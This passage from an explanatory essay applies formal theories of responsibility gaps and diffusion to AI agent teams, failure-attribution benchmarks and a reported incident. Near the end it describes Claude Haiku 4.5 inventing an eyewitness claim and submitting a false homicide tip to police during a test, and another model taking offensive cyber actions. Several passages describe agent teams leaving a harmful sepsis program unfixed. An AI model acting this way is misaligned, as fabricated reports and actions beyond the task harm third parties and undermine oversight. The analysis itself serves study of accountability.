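Braham and van Hees prove that any procedure with neither voids nor fragmentation has a dictator, someone who can impose any outcome from the start. The proof requires at least three possible outcomes, and they treat every feature of an outcome as relevant, even, in a hiring decision, whether the new employee is bald. They also assume that an action which does the most to bring about a feature also does the most to avoid contributing to its opposite, and acknowledge that it may be hard to establish when this holds. The theorem shows only that a procedure without a dictator could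 produce a void or fragmentation, not that either is likely.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids, because a void could let culpable managers escape responsibility after a disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak. This seems the right choice, as fragmentation often arises just because people did different things. A committee member who voted for Alice should not have to answer for the hiring of a man. But the results can be uncomfortable. On this account, people in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader in the 2000 US presidential election were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, although most of them were much further from Bush politically than from Al Gore.

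### How hard is it to check a procedure?

Shi's method finds responsibility gaps in time proportional to the size of the game tree, but the tree may be enormous. A formula can be much shorter. For fifty factories, "not everyone pollutes" states the rule in one line, while the corresponding table has more than a quadrillion cells.

Jiang and Naumov study procedures described by such formulas, in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and only bad outcomes need a responsible agent. They prove the following:

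| Property to check | Complexity |
|---|---|
| **Diffusion-free** | Π₂-complete |
| **Gap-free** | Π₃-complete |
| **Both** | Π₂-complete |

The subscript is the number of alternating "for every" and "there is" steps in the question. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether there is a *y* that meets some easily checked condition. For a Π₂ problem, it means deciding whether there is such a *y* for every *x*, and for a Π₃ problem, whether for every *x* there is a *y* that works for every *z*. Complexity theorists generally expect each extra step to make the hardest problems harder.

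A procedure is gap-free if, for every combination of actions that ends badly, there is an agent with an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome for every later response. It is diffusion-free if, for every bad history and every pair of alternatives that two agents could have chosen, there is a response from later agents that would have defeated at least one of those alternatives. The first condition has three steps ("for every", "there is", "for every"), while the second has only the first two.

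Checking both properties together is easier than checking for gaps alone, because each property simplifies the check for the other. Suppose an agent can guarantee a good outcome when her turn comes. If she is to be the only one responsible for a bad outcome, her move must decide whether the outcome is good or bad. Otherwise, a later agent might also have a chance to prevent the bad outcome and fail to take it. The third step, checking her alternative against every later response, is therefore unnecessary.

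This reasoning also limits what a designer can achieve. Jiang and Naumov stress that many non-trivial procedures have neither gaps nor diffusion, and that the dictatorship theorems cover only particular classes of procedure. But in their setting, every history that ends badly must include an agent whose single move decided between a good outcome and a bad one, as Ann's does when she dresses last. That agent is a dictator in Naumov and Tao's sense, at least at that point.

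Allowing higher-order responsibility makes checking even harder. Deciding whether the gap of order *d* is empty is complete for the class with 2*d* + 1 steps, so each further order adds two steps. These are worst-case results for compact descriptions, and a committee with only a few members can write out its tree. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers of large systems cannot rely on testing candidate procedures one by one for gaps and diffusion.

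## What can these models do for real AI systems?

The examples so far specify what each agent could do and what each action would have led to. When a team of AI agents fails at a real task, there is usually only a log of what happened. Many of these agents run on large language models and act by writing messages and calling tools such as a web browser, so the log is mostly text.

### What a verdict needs

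The model that Gladyshev and colleagues use specifies which actions each agent can take in each state, which states the agent cannot tell apart, and what can follow each combination of actions. Somebody must also decide which outcomes are bad. An ordinary log contains much less:

| A verdict needs | An ordinary log contains | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **The actions open to each agent** | the actions each agent took | whether the agent had an alternative |
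| **What each agent knew** | what each agent wrote, but often not what it had read | whether the agent could tell which alternative would work |
| **What would have followed other actions** | one history | whether any alternative would have prevented the outcome |
| **Which outcomes are bad** | the task, and sometimes the correct answer | what there is to be responsible for |

If the record doesn't show what agents knew, the only judgments of responsibility we can't make are those that depend on that knowledge. Not knowing what would have happened if agents had acted differently is more serious, because passive, counterfactual and active responsibility all depend on it. No further evidence is needed when an action determines the outcome by itself. For example, an agent that sends an email could have prevented the sending by not doing it.

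Failures are easier to trace when the log records what each agent read as well as what it produced. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs, including the prompts, earlier messages and tool results that each agent received. A language model searching the full logs correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 66% of cases and the responsible step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs, the figures were 54% and 17%.

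A list of the messages sent is not enough either. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), agents arranged group meals and trips, each acting for a different person. One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, the request had been sent to the agent that completed them. But it was in the model's input at that moment in only 47–67% of cases, depending on the model. A judge who looked only at the messages would conclude that many of these agents had ignored a request they had not yet read.

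One can investigate what would have followed a different action by editing a step and running the system again. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with an existing team of agents and turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes. However, language models may respond differently each time, so a successful rerun does not show that the edit caused the success. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders without changing anything, the new run fulfilled the request 45.5% of the time with Claude Opus 5 and 30.3% with Claude Sonnet 5. One would need to compare many edited reruns with many unedited ones. Even this comparison would give only probabilities, which suit risk-based notions of responsibility better than a claim about what would have happened on one occasion.

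### Which agent failed, and when?

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed using language models to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by 127 teams of agents trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and step in each failure.

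Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the step where it happened, but was right only 14.2% of the time.

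By October 2026, scores were much higher. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace which agent used information from which other agent, then follow the error back from the wrong answer. They also look for loops in which agents keep repeating a failed attempt. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the method has no access to the correct answer to the original question.

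| Method | Agent, hand-designed team | Step, hand-designed team | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| **Whole log at once** | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| **Step by step** | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| **Tracing the error** | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Of the eleven methods Liao and colleagues compare, theirs has the highest scores for finding the step. But all these figures measure agreement with the experts' labels, which are uncertain. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and found the label doubtful in 14. In seven of those 14, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

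*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts independently labelled 289 logs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that many failures have no single root cause. The formal definitions support this, since several agents can each be passively responsible for the same outcome. Ma and colleagues also found that several edits could each repair the same failure.

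### Is a decisive error the same as responsibility?

Zhang and colleagues call an error *decisive* if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If several errors are decisive, they select the earliest.

Zhang and colleagues' definition resembles passive responsibility but assumes that every later agent acts correctly. The passive test instead keeps the other agents' strategies fixed, including any mistakes they would have made anyway. *ReCast* (2026) is closer to the passive test because it defines a decisive error by running the system again from the corrected step.

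Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. This is the achievement version of "seeing to it", in which whoever removes the last alternative is responsible. Taken literally, this criterion would assign most failures to the agent that gives the final answer, since a capable agent might still answer correctly at that point. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering roles. If a verifier missed an error it was supposed to catch, they attribute the failure to the verifier.

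Suppose a researcher agent supplies a wrong figure to a checker agent, which can correct it, approve it or replace it before sending out the answer. The definitions give different results depending on the checker's strategy:

| Definition | The checker approves any figure | The checker always substitutes its own wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Earliest error, with later steps put right** | researcher | researcher |
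| **Earliest error, with the system run again** | researcher | checker |
| **Step at which failure became inevitable** | checker | checker |
| **Passive responsibility** | both | checker |
| **Counterfactual responsibility** | checker | checker |

If the checker approves everything, the passive verdict is the most useful to a developer, who could repair either agent. If the checker always substitutes its own wrong figure, blaming the researcher would mislead the developer, because repairing the researcher would change nothing.

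Sometimes two agents each make a mistake that would have ruined the result on its own. Under the formal models, the two agents would be responsible as a pair. *DCFA* (2026) instead selects the single mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most. *VerifyMAS* (2026) allows several responsible agents but excludes any that merely followed a faulty agent's instructions. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) observes that researchers in this field have no unified definition of what they are attributing. Benchmark scores would be easier to interpret if designers stated which formal notion their labels follow.

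### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents may also behave worse in a team than alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each programmer.

One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which in this task is fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the detection rate of the team's program was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program.

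Another task was to recommend news articles, the most viewed of which were mostly misinformation. Here the team using Mythos Preview did 3 points worse than the single agent, the smallest gap of the five models tested.

To measure diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read every transcript of the sepsis job. The model recorded whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, saw that it was failing patients, and tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents that saw the harm left it to someone else or argued that it did not need fixing. It had to support each finding with a quotation. Teams using Mythos Preview tested the program and discovered harm less often than single agents, and were less likely to fix what they found.

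The table shows the estimated gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged over the five models. For the sepsis job, safety means the share of cases caught, and for the article recommendation job, it means the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent instead of a team** | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| **A group chat** | 12.5 | 4.3 |
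| **A safety lead** | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| **A safety document from the manager** | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| **A safety lead and a safety document** | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any file. In the sepsis job, naming a lead helped slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent, but it made hardly any difference to the news recommender. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help in the sepsis job.

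In the sepsis job, testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it together accounted statistically for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. In the news job, they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but not these behaviours, so the 84% does not prove that the behaviours caused the difference. The effect of naming a lead is stronger evidence, though only for the sepsis job.

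### Is this diffusion in the formal sense?

Srinivasan and colleagues measure behavioural diffusion, in which agents in a team fail to prevent a harm that they would have prevented alone. They point out that this differs from Naumov and Tao's formal notion of diffusion, which depends on who could have prevented the outcome.

Naming a safety lead can change how the team behaves without reducing formal diffusion. All eight programmers could edit files in the shared workspace, so if one of them could have repaired the program, others probably could have too. They keep that power after a lead is named. To remove the formal diffusion, a designer would have to stop the other programmers from repairing the program, which would leave the team without a backup if the lead missed something.

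Behavioural diffusion may also occur where there is a responsibility gap under the formal models. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' settings, four to sixteen agents, each working for a different researcher, shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

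Paliskara and colleagues interpret this as consistent with nobody taking responsibility for setting priorities. But no single agent could guarantee that the budget was used well, because the others could always submit more jobs. So if the agents waste the budget, there may be nobody counterfactually responsible. The comparison is also less direct than in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, because these agents served different people and had no common goal.

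Adding a lead improved the shared-budget results at every team size. For the group orders, letting only a lead complete the order did about as well as rerunning the system unchanged. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate on previously failed runs to 73.1% with Opus 5 and 62.3% with Sonnet 5. Putting one agent in charge does not help much if that agent acts before it has the information it needs.

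### Dividing the work of avoiding a collision

Controllers for robots and cars can use a measure of responsibility while they are running. Mu and colleagues, whose agents plan with degrees of responsibility, cite Cosner and colleagues (2023) as another example of responsibility-aware agents. Cosner and colleagues start from a *control barrier function*, a mathematical condition that limits how quickly a system may approach an unsafe state. When two cars are close, the condition applies to their combined motion, so the controller needs a way to divide the correction between them. Cosner and colleagues learn this division from driving data.

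Suppose two cars will avoid a collision if their braking adds up to 4 metres per second squared. A car that expects no help must brake by the full 4, which is safe but very cautious. If the cars share responsibility equally, each brakes by 2 and relies on the other to do the same.

Suppose the first car brakes by 2, the other does not brake, and they collide. Both are passively responsible, since either could have prevented the collision by braking harder. Under the agreed division, only the second car is at fault. The division accounts for how much each driver was supposed to do, which the passive test leaves out. But if the division comes from data, it reflects how people usually drive, and careless habits could become part of the standard.

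### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police form for information about the murder. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

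According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police told reporters that the false homicide tip was flagged as spam and did not reach investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), nobody at Anthropic or in the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September.

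| Stage | What happened | Who could have prevented what |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the test** | Anthropic gave the model access to live websites | Anthropic could have prevented any false tip by keeping the test offline |
| **18 July** | The model invented a tip and submitted it | The model could have prevented the tip by not submitting the form |
| **18 July to 28 September** | The tip went unnoticed | Anthropic could have shortened the delay by checking its logs sooner |
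| **28 September to 9 October** | Anthropic found the tip and then published its report | Anthropic could have published the information sooner |

If we count the model as an agent, both it and Anthropic are counterfactually responsible for the false tip, because each had an option that was certain to prevent it. Prohibiting form submissions would have been a weaker safeguard than keeping the model offline, because it would have worked only if the model had obeyed. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nothing on record shows that they could have recognised the tip as false themselves.

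Under Shi's combined notion, the model is responsible for seeing to the false tip if the game begins when the model reaches the police form, but not if it begins with Anthropic's decision to use live websites.

Even if the model could not tell a real police form from a practice page, Naumov and Tao's knowledge condition would not excuse it, because leaving the form alone was safe in both cases. One can also test whether ignorance made any difference. In its assessment of separate cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. This is good evidence against the excuse that it thought this was only a test, and a log alone could not have provided it.

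### Can an AI agent bear responsibility?

In the formal models, anything that has a choice counts as an agent, even a state of a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 can therefore be counterfactually responsible in this sense whether or not anyone should blame it.

The philosopher Christian List argues that some AI systems might qualify as responsible agents in their own right. He compares them to companies, which people already hold responsible although a company is not a person. On this view, responsibility depends on whether a system can pursue goals and respond to reasons, including moral ones. A language-model agent that can explain a rule and apply it to a new case has at least some of these abilities, though a correct explanation does not prove that the agent acts on it.

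On the opposing view, an AI agent can only pass responsibility on to the people who make or use it. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, argued that nobody can hold a machine responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. An AI agent also has no money of its own to compensate a victim. After the false tip, Anthropic had to act, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

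A formal model can represent either view. To represent the second, the modeler treats the AI system as part of the environment, like the weather, and asks what the people could have prevented. Anthropic remains responsible for the false tip in either case, so blaming the AI system does not excuse its maker. The choice matters more when a customer gives an AI agent an ordinary instruction and it does something harmful that nobody expected. If the customer's only certain way to prevent the harm was not to use the agent, the customer is responsible under the counterfactual test, which seems unfair. The maker is usually a better candidate, because it can test the agent, restrict what it can do and correct it afterwards. But a formal model can assign responsibility to the maker only if it includes the maker.
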